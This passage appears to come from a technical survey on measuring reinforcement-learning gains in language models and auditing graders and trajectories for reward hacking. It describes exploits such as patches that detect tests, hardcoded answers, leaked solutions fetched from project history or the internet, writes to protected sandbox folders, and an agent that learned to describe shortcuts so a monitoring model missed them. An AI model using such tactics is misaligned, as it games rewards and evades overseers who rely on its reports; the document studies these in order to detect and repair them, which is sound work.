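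Better reliability at each step can make an agent more likely to complete a long task. An agent that handles each step correctly 80% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so about 36% of the time. In a test with few attempts, the first agent would seem unable to do the task.

Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve may also depend on where training begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly concentrated probability on answers the model already gave. On current evidence, developers can claim that training extended what a model solves within a stated number of attempts and turns, but not yet that the ability was absent before training.

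### What a reader needs to re-score both models

Most of these errors are easy to find if the developers keep the right files for both models.

| Item to keep | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every raw output, including failed and truncated ones | Apply another extractor, count abstentions and calculate pass@k for any *k* up to the number of samples |
| The exact text each model received, including its chat template | Find differences between the prompts |
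| Temperature, output limit, number of attempts and turn limit | Check that the budgets match |
| The extractor's code and version, and the share of each model's outputs in which it found an answer | See whether it missed more of the starting model's answers |
| The test questions and answer key, with a hash | Confirm that both models had the same test |
| Both checkpoints | Repeat the comparison with other prompts or budgets |

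Lyu's study shows that scoring the outputs a second time takes little compute, since every step after generating them runs on a laptop. The release includes hashes of all 264 output files, and each file records the hash of the questions used to produce it. Because of a size limit, the release includes only eight of the files themselves, and readers have to ask for the rest.

Readers can't correct every mismatch from stored outputs. If the starting model had a worse prompt or a shorter output limit, a reader needs the checkpoint to generate new answers. Different turn limits may also require new attempts, because cutting off a long attempt after two turns doesn't show what an agent would have done if it had known it had only two. Zhai and colleagues ran separate attempts for every turn limit they tested.

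## Ablations and control runs that test what caused the gain

Even when a gain has been measured fairly, some of what developers usually want to credit to the reward might have appeared whatever the reward was. Training also exposes the model to thousands of prompts, familiarises it with an answer format and strengthens behaviours it already had.

To separate these effects from the information in the reward, developers compare the real run with a control run that differs only in its reward. Write Δ(*R*) for the average gain over seeds when the reward is *R*. The information in the true reward then adds

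Δ(true reward) − Δ(control reward),

where the control reward lacks that information. Developers can also ablate a component, such as a penalty or a tool, to find out whether the recipe needs it. Or they can keep the task and change only the grader, for example from a few weak tests to many thorough ones, to find out whether the grader's mistakes affected what the model learned. A write-up can report a dozen removed components and still have no evidence that the reward's information mattered.

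### Random rewards that raised accuracy

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the true reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| An answer earns the reward if | What the reward can teach | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the answer key | Which answers are correct | 29.1 |
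| It matches the starting model's most common answer | What the model already tends to believe | 27.1 |
| It matches a common wrong answer | Which wrong answers are popular, and how to finish with a readable answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | Nothing | 21.4 |
| It contains a non-empty answer box | The format | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss is the cleanest of these controls because the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right. Rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them also reinforces reasoning that is largely correct.

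The two runs may have improved in different ways, so the 21.4-point gain with random rewards doesn't show that about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain with true rewards was unrelated to correct answers. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although it couldn't run any. This share rose to 95.6% with random rewards, while with true rewards it rose and then fell as the model became more accurate without code. We therefore can't tell from the control how the true reward produced its gain. But the control does show that a model can gain 21 points on this test without any information about correctness, so a gain of that size is poor evidence that a model learned from its reward.

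The effect also depended on the model and the test. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, the true reward had a clear advantage over the others, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Why a random reward can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its previous value. Under random rewards, the advantages average zero, so without clipping the updates should cancel out on average. Clipping leaves a small bias that pushes a probability up if it has fallen below the permitted band and down if it has risen above it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it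 on either side. For a token at 0.85, the top of the band would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Over many updates, the model should do more of what it already tended to do.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code. The starting model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 28.0% of those without. If these rates had stayed the same, the increase in responses with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or half of the gain from random rewards. To test the habit directly, Shao and colleagues rewarded the answer format only in responses without Python, and the format reward stopped helping. But the wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so the use of code can't be the whole explanation.

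To test whether clipping caused the gain, the researchers disabled it in three ways: turning it off in the code, enlarging the batch used for each update, and generating fewer answers at a time. None gave a reliable gain. Using several methods was sensible because removing a component often changes something else too, and each method had different side effects.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison of runs with and without clipping several times and came to the opposite conclusion from Shao and colleagues. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes declined. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens, which they calculate is too few to drive the learning. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, since Shao and colleagues also found that unclipped runs varied greatly with the seed and sometimes reached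 high accuracy.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination instead. If the model has memorized the test problems, almost any training that teaches it the expected format could help it retrieve the answers. Besides probing for memorized problems, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, gave unstable results with no reliable gain under random rewards, and quickly got much worse when wrong answers were rewarded. This fits the contamination account, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are pure calculation, often with long decimal answers, and exact matches were so rare that the researchers had to use a graded reward.

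Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* units, compared with true rewards. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The formula is symmetric, so the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second argument, that for a strong model less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. In their experiments, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

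They conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gains. The small Qwen model may be contaminated and still failed, which suggests that contamination isn't enough. But the successful Llama model doesn't show that a gain can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in the models it was built from. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* and consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

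### The same answers and rewards, but different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the model that generates the answers from the model that learns from them. The study used two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint answered a set of school arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination. For each set, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same rewards.

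| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so it can't explain the difference. The comparison using the earlier checkpoint's answers is weak because one run of the later checkpoint gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison using the later checkpoint's answers is stronger evidence because the average gain is still about 11.7 points without the best run. The problems were newly generated,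 so the model could not have memorized them from a published test.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. One condition kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, and the other removed it. Both conditions used 32 seeds and the same checkpoint, which started at 20.5%. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5% on real problems, while no run without it exceeded 23% at any evaluation. The model had no problems to practise on and no information about correct answers, so the successful runs must have drawn on abilities it already had. The researchers acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing each next token.

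They describe what such training can bring out of a model as its *reachability*. For a starting checkpoint θ₀, a training budget *B* and a set of permitted training procedures,

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E[*J*(A_B(θ₀))].

Here A_B(θ₀) is the checkpoint that procedure A produces within the budget, *J* is its performance on the task, E averages over the randomness of training, and sup takes the best such average over all permitted procedures. Models with the same score can differ greatly in reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

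The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how far the model can improve under permitted procedures that use no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that rewards assigned by independent coin tosses meet this condition, because replacing the answer key with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. The decisions about when to stop and which run to keep must also ignore the answer key. Picking the run with the highest test score breaks that rule, so the 80.0% and 68.5% above describe particular runs and do not estimate reachability.

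### The baseline a claim has to beat

If developers claim that a model learned from its reward, its gain should be clearly larger than the gain from a random reward. At OLMo-2's checkpoint from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, so the correct answers mattered. At a checkpoint from early in the next stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, so a 25-point gain from correct rewards would not have been evidence that the model learned from them.

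The control needs several seeds. Four of the eight runs behind that 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the 13.5% they started from. A developer who ran the control once could easily have concluded that random rewards did nothing. The control must also begin from the same checkpoint as the real run. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so a control result from another model, or even another version of the same model, is of little use.

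A reward for format alone is a good second control because it separates learning to present an answer from learning to find one. On MATH-500, the random reward gave a larger gain than the format reward, so developers can't assume that the format reward will be the harder control to beat. Gupta and Joshi recommend using both controls, tests newer than the model, and more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

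If training on the true reward beats both controls, the model must have learned something from that reward, but some of what it learned may come from the grader's mistakes. A grader that rewards an exploit still gives the model information, so training on it could easily beat training on rewards assigned by coin toss. To find out whether the mistakes mattered, developers have to compare two graders that make different numbers of them.

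### Leaky and hardened tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made this comparison with MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. Some wrong programs pass its original tests, which number about three per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds per condition. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in the leaky condition and the added tests in the hardened condition. The two conditions used the same tasks, seeds and settings.

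The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang then gave both sets of models 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from another Python benchmark, and scored all the answers with extra tests. The models trained on the hardened tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

An experiment that is too small will often find no significant difference even when one exists. Zhang therefore set a margin of 1.5 points in advance and tested whether the data could rule out a loss that large. The upper limit for the loss, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, which supports the claim that training on these leaky tests lowered performance by less than 1.5 points in this setting.

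The margin is generous relative to the gain from training. Both conditions gained only about 2 points over the starting model on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Zhang also warns that the experiment could not reliably detect true differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, and makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Two other small models gave similar bounds on the loss. In 800-step runs of those two models, the share of the reward that went to wrong programs did not grow, but for one of them the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

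The leak may have done so little damage because GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, whether it is correct or wrong. The update favours wrong programs alone when every passing answer in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The wrong programs also looked like honest attempts and had no common trick that the model could learn to repeat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with such a trick, in which the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. A null result with one grader therefore doesn't carry over to a grader whose errors the model can trigger at will.

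### When a full repeat costs too much

Most developers cannot afford to repeat a large training run several times with a useless reward, but they can get part of the evidence at a lower cost.

The controls that take the least compute require no training. If developers suspect that training merely strengthened an existing habit, they can prompt the starting model to show it. Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4%. Developers can also check whether the starting model already showed a suspicious behaviour. Zhang sampled programs from the starting models, kept those that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones, and looked for 11 wrong outputs that had often earned reward in training. Nine of the 11 were at least as common in the starting models' samples as in the trained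 models'.

Short branches from a shared checkpoint test the effect of training with far less compute than full runs of each variant. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using a limited number of expensive checks to suppress reward hacking. They started every variant from the same checkpoint, gave it the same prompts in the same order, and trained it for only 40 steps. Matching the variants this way removes much of the noise from the comparison, but a branch can stop too early. In one variant, the hacking rate had fallen to 2.0% by about step 20 but was back at 10.2% in the last five steps, and it reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued. Short branches can also make a random-reward control look too weak, because random rewards took longer to work than other rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

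A third option is to store one set of answers and train several variants on it, as Mao and colleagues did. This avoids generating new answers for each variant, which often takes a large share of the compute. But the model never learns from the consequences of its own changed behaviour, so the method is unsuitable for testing whether an exploit would grow. Running the controls on a smaller model saves even more compute, but it is the least reliable of these options because the response to random rewards varies so much with model size and family.

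Developers who can do only a few extra runs should start with the random-reward control, using at least a few seeds, and then run the format-reward control. If they know that the grader makes mistakes, they should next run a comparison with a stricter grader. Ablations of individual components help improve the training recipe, but most can wait because a claim about the reward doesn't depend on them. Without any control, developers can still report that performance rose after training with the reward, but not that the reward caused the increase.

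### Deciding on the comparison in advance

A team that runs many ablations can usually find one that supports its claim. If ten changes have no effect and the team tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is about 40%. *Preregistration* guards against this. Before the runs start, the team writes down the variants, the number of seeds and steps, the main measure and the result that would count against its claim, and stores the document where others can check its date.

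Zhang's experiment shows the risk of choosing a comparison after seeing the data. On the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests were known to leak, the models trained on the leaky tests did worse by 1.60 points (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), and the difference had the same sign for all five seeds. But Zhang chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results. After correction for 106 possible ways of dividing them, the evidence was much weaker, with *p*-values between 0.09 and 0.39, and in one of the other two models the difference went the other way. The paper labels every result as either confirmatory or exploratory, and it labels this one exploratory.

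Predictions are also more convincing when researchers commit to them before the runs. Li and colleagues used a calculation on the starting checkpoint to predict whether each of 39 runs would suppress hacking, and 33 of the predictions held. They had registered 16 predictions before the runs, and 13 of those held. Of the 23 they did not register beforehand, 20 held. The similar success rates suggest that hindsight did not produce the overall result.

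Preregistration can't fix a poor design. A margin that is too wide makes a reassuring result easy to get, and five paired seeds can't give an exact one-sided *p*-value below 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five agree. Preregistered plans can also fail in practice. Zhang planned to check a sample of the wrongly rewarded programs by hand, but abandoned the first check because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests, and its replacement also failed. The next version of the plan required an audit of all 2,821 such programs, and the estimated share that was actually wrong was 48%, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Zhang published every version of the plan along with the failed checks, so readers can see that the changes came before any results on held-out performance.

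## Auditing the environments and graders

Zhang's leaky tests did little measurable harm, but a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular word ruined the model trained on it. Developers therefore need to know what kinds of mistakes their graders make. In an environment audit, they look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, whether or not the trained agent has used them. They can do this before training begins, because an audit requires only the task, the grader and a reference solution.

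A grader can reward wrong work (a *false positive*) or fail to reward correct work (a *false negative*). Most audits search for false positives, because an agent needs one to hack the reward.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a task is to repair a function that sorts names incorrectly when they contain accents, and the tests check only three names. An audit of this task would have five steps:

1. **Attack.** An attacking model proposes answers that should pass without doing the task, such as a function that stores the correct order of those three names.
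2. **Run.** The auditors run each proposed answer under the real grader, since many will fail.
3. **Compare.** They compare every passing answer with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both on new inputs. Otherwise a correct repair could count as an exploit.
4. **Repair.** They fix the flaw, for example by adding a test with other names.
5. **Test the repair.** They confirm that the reference solution still passes and that the wrong answer now fails.

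The auditors then attack the repaired task again, because it may have other flaws. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this cycle for 102 command-line tasks. Before any repairs, Claude Opus 5 cheated the grader in 99.3% of attempts when it had read the grader's code. After up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, 63.1% of attempts still succeeded. Making a single repair after collecting up to 15 successful attacks was less effective, with 83.3% of attempts succeeding.

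### An audit of coding tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audits 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. An agent reads a bug report and submits a patch (a set of code changes), and the grader runs the project's tests on it. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and had to avoid that solution.

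Rajan ran 127 of the attacker's patches, and 25 of them passed, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference solution with at most a trivial change. For the other 11, another model wrote programs that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and at least one passing patch per task behaved differently from the reference. Some of these patches returned the value a test expected, and others applied the repair only when they detected the tests. Rajan calls a task *hackable* if a patch that behaves differently from the reference passes, so 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%, were hackable. Without the comparison, all 14 tasks would have counted, or 28.6%.

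Rajan then repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference solution.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the fault report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

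When the attacker had not seen the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 4% when it had seen the reference and knew what to avoid. If a repair is small, the shortest passing patch is often the right one, and the model may also have memorized some of these well-known repairs. An agent in training wouldn't normally see the reference, so 32.0% is a better guide to what such an agent might find, while 57.8% better reflects what the tests allow.

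A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid repair, so the last column counts only differences on inputs that the fault report describes. Rajan also read the first attacker's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 tasks, or 16.3%.

### Why a hackability rate needs a named attacker

Every row of the table used the same tests, yet the hackability rate varied from 22.4% to 57.8%. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the attack. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. In three runs with the reference, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but together the runs covered 35 different tasks (71%).

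A report should also state what the attacker could see. In the repaired environments of Zeng and colleagues, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when it had the grader's code and 12.1% when it did not. In a separate audit, the same researchers used three models without access to the graders' code and found exploits for 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks, or 22%. This is close to Rajan's 22.4% only by coincidence, since the tasks, attackers and access all differed.

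Repeating the attack measures only how much the attacker varies from run to run. Sonnet 5.5's three rates had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but with 49 tasks the sampling error is about ±14 points. Even that figure assumes a random sample, but Rajan used the first tasks in the dataset, which came from two of its 12 projects.

Running the exploits validates an audit more directly than checking whether existing agents do unusually well on the tasks it flags. Across 134 published sets of results, agents' pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap arose because the attacker could only flag tasks it could pass, and those tasks are also easier for other agents. Combining the three attacker runs left some evidence of a further effect (*p* = 0.014).

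### Testing the repairs

Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits on 11 tasks, three of which later proved to be false alarms. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Some of these had ordinary programming mistakes, and others contradicted the documented behaviour of the code. Adding the failing tests to the grader would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

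Having a model judge the repairs was not a reliable substitute for running the tests. Over four versions of the procedure, a judge model approved 92 tests as blocking their target exploit. Running the tests gave a clear result for 61 of them, and the judge was right about only 31. In the version that did not first discard tests that failed on the reference, the judge labeled seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey.

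Running everything also exposed two mistakes in the audit's own code. A later experiment had overwritten a file of exploits, so 19 of the 20 exploits targeted in three of the repair runs were not the verified ones. A second script dropped any part of a patch that failed to apply and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. An evidence package should therefore include the exact text of each exploit and a log showing that it applied in full.

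### Wrong fixes among rewarded trajectories

Tests can also accept wrong answers when nobody is trying to exploit them. Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories, each kept because its final patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward even though the training was supervised.

Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, alongside the reference solutions. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference on an input that the task described. A model then reviewed those cases under fixed criteria and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see the first review, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Rajan had already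 set aside the patches whose text matched the reference, about 7% of those examined, so the rate among all the trajectories would be slightly lower.

The same method found that 5.4% of the fixes in a second training set, R2E-Gym, were wrong, as were 2.3% in a sample from a newer set released by NVIDIA. Rajan counted a repair only after running it. By that standard, 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually confirmed in the first set now have a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails.

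### Costs and limits

These audits are cheap. The three runs of the stronger attacker and their comparisons cost $14.36 in model use, or about 29 cents per task. The comparisons for the 873 trajectories cost $45.88. Human review is far more expensive, and it can miss flaws too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker then found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired version.

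The most serious limitation of the training-data audit is that it has no human labels. Models from one family did all the reviewing and also wrote the comparison programs, so they may share the same blind spots. A programmer could provide a useful check by reading even a few dozen of the 169 differing patches. The comparison programs can also miss differences, so each count of hackable tasks is a lower bound for that attacker under Rajan's definition.

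An attacking model looks for shortcuts, so it may overlook a loose grader. Rajan therefore tried *grader mutation* on 40 scientific tasks, damaging the reference solution's output in known ways, such as rescaling it or adding noise, and then grading the result. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and Rajan's earlier attacks had failed on all five of those tasks.

### Audits that continue during training

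An audit before training can miss flaws that the policy learns to exploit only later. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 coding environments with known kinds of flaw. They had first shown the model examples of hacking, so it hacked more readily than an ordinary model. When they repaired only the flaws they could find at the start, they fixed nine environments, and hacks made up 37.2% of attempts over the run, compared with 36.9% without any repair.

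*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes audits both before and during training. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent compared its own judgment of each attempt with the reward. Disagreement suggested that the tests were either too weak (they passed an attempt that looked wrong) or too strict (they failed one that looked right). Where a task had a reference solution, the developers also ran its tests eight times to find unstable results. A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, and the developers repaired what it found, repeating the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment. They continued to audit trajectories throughout training.

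Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited 147 environments while training a language model to work in teams of agents. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for suspicious commands, impossible rewards and lost sessions. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that one fixed answer earned it. To see what the agents had built, they reconstructed the three best results in each environment. In total, they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table lists the kinds of reward flaw, and some environments had more than one.

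| Kind of flaw | Typical remedy | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer or details of hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | Give credit only above the level of guessing | 16 |
| The agent's program passes the work to an existing tool | Check the source code and how the program was built | 15 |
| The solution is recoverable from files, project history or the internet | Remove it and restrict access | 14 |
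| Activity itself earns reward, or doing nothing scores as well as trying | Reward only the final result and compare it with a passive agent | 11 |
| The program stores the answers to public test cases | Generate new cases for each submission | 2 |

Fixing one flaw often led agents to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed solutions from the history of one set of coding projects, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers concluded that a repair should ensure a general property, such as "the solution is unavailable", and not just block the route that agents had used.

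### What a hacking share below 2% means

In the final training runs of *MiMo-V2.6*, the share of trajectories logged as confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. For many of the coding tasks, the grader that confirmed a hack also set the trajectory's reward to zero. Training therefore discouraged the hacks this grader could detect, so we can't determine from the log alone whether the models hacked less or hacked in ways the grader missed.

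Let *h* be the true share of hacks, *r* the detector's *recall* (the share of hacks it catches), and *f* the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. Then

logged share = *r·h* + *f*(1 − *h*).

If a detector logs 2% of attempts as hacks and raises no false alarms, the true share of hacks is about 2.2% if its recall is 90%, but 40% if its recall is 5%.

Recall can fall that far, as it did in one of Lu and colleagues' runs. A language model read each answer and the agent's reasoning, and any answer it flagged lost its reward. The agent learned to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering, and recall fell below 1% after step 67. A separate check that had no effect on the reward found hacks in 68% of attempts over the last ten steps. The detector would have caught hacks in fewer than 0.7% of attempts, so its log would have shown a lower hack rate than Xiaomi's.

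This doesn't show that the same thing happened in *MiMo-V2.6*. Its grader could inspect the code and run tests, and such evidence is harder to disguise than an explanation. When Lu and colleagues based a penalty on how the code behaved when run, actual hacking averaged 0.14% of attempts. But the 2% figure also depends on what counts as a hack. The *MiMo-V2.6* grader cancelled a reward when it confirmed that the agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer. Wrong patches that merely passed weak tests, like those Rajan found, would not meet that condition.

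Outside evidence also suggests that the screening missed something. Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks in the environments Xiaomi released with *MiMo-V2.6*, about a fifth, still had the solution in the project's version history. The released tasks may not match those in Xiaomi's own run, so this doesn't contradict the 2%. But it shows that a search can miss a common flaw if it stops when one attacker finds nothing.

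A low hacking share is convincing only if developers also estimate the detector's recall late in training, using a check that doesn't influence the reward. They could have people label a random sample of trajectories, including ones the detector passed. They could also plant flaws in the environments, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does, so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent exploited one. The detector's recall may be lower for kinds of flaw that weren't planted.

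### Graders that reject correct work

An OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found that the graders for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare a final answer with a stored one also reject correct answers, 7–14% of them in mathematics and 42–65% on general science questions, though they rarely accept wrong ones. The usual cause is an unexpected format, such as "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2".

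Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that a grader rewards and *b* the share of correct answers it rejects. A model with true accuracy *p* then has an average reward of

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

On MATH-500, one rule-based grader had *a* = 0 and *b* = 10.4%, while a language model grader had *a* = 33.6% and *b* = 16.2%. If true accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, the average reward would rise by 9 points under the first grader and 5 under the second. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If they also depend on its style, the agent can learn the style that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because its grader rejected English.

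False negatives can also weaken training. In one experiment in the survey, correcting them raised the final average score from 51.8 to 54.5. False negatives matter most when they are related to the agent's behaviour. For example, if a grader crashes on long but correct programs and records a zero, training will discourage long programs.

A grader that accepts the reference solution can still produce false negatives, because a test may require some incidental detail of that solution. Auditors should also test independently written correct solutions and read a sample of failed attempts. When Zeng and colleagues repaired one task, the grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one because the repaired task no longer collected a file that the solution needed. Across their 102 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of honest attempts after repairs that had passed such checks, but only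 71.2% after unchecked repairs. The unchecked repairs also made attacks slightly less successful, so a lower attack success rate alone is poor evidence of a better grader.

A detector that cancels rewards can cause the same problem. When Lu and colleagues' detector read only the code, without the agent's reasoning, it wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions and penalized about 86 of them for every real exploit it caught. They instead left the reward alone and used each alarm only to propose a repair, which they accepted only if the flagged answer then failed while known good solutions still passed. If the flagged answer is correct, no repair that respects the task description should meet both conditions. The detector raised 448 false alarms in two runs, and these checks rejected every resulting repair.

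The reference solution is sometimes wrong. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer considered harmless, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. Developers who find such a case should correct the description or the reference before writing new tests from it.

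## Auditing what the agent did

An environment audit finds ways to earn reward without doing the task, and a trajectory audit checks whether the agent used them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that earned the same reward on the same task, which was to match noisy billing records to customers. One wrote a program that worked from the records. The other downloaded the hidden answers from a public copy of the task and put them into the required format. Auditors could tell the agents apart only by examining what each had done.

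### Choosing and labelling trajectories

Training usually produces far more trajectories than people can read. To estimate how common reward hacking is, auditors need a random sample, preferably from several stages of training, because hacking may begin late. If they only want examples, they can find them faster by picking suspicious trajectories, such as those with unusually high rewards or very few steps, but they can't estimate a rate from that sample. An audit can use both kinds of sample if the auditors report them separately.

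Labellers should read each sampled trajectory from beginning to end. Zheng and colleagues collected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and three people labelled each one. In the 314 that contained hacking, agents typically did some legitimate work first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through, and the median first success at 76%. Researchers deliberately elicited some of the exploits, so the 69% share of trajectories with hacking isn't an estimate of how often agents hack.

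The labellers also need a written definition that settles borderline cases in advance. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks disagreed about failed exploits, minor breaches of the rules, and honest solutions that followed an abandoned exploit. Zheng and colleagues count failed attempts as hacks. In one such attempt, an agent used the sandbox's control service to write its answer into a protected folder, but the grader rejected the file and gave the agent no reward. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, count a trajectory as hacked only if the agent obtains reward by subverting the measurement, so this attempt would not qualify. They also list what is allowed, such as using less computing power while still doing the real task. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would give different hacking rates for the same trajectories.

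At least two people should label the same trajectories independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when hacking is rare. If each of them marks 5% of trajectories as hacked, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

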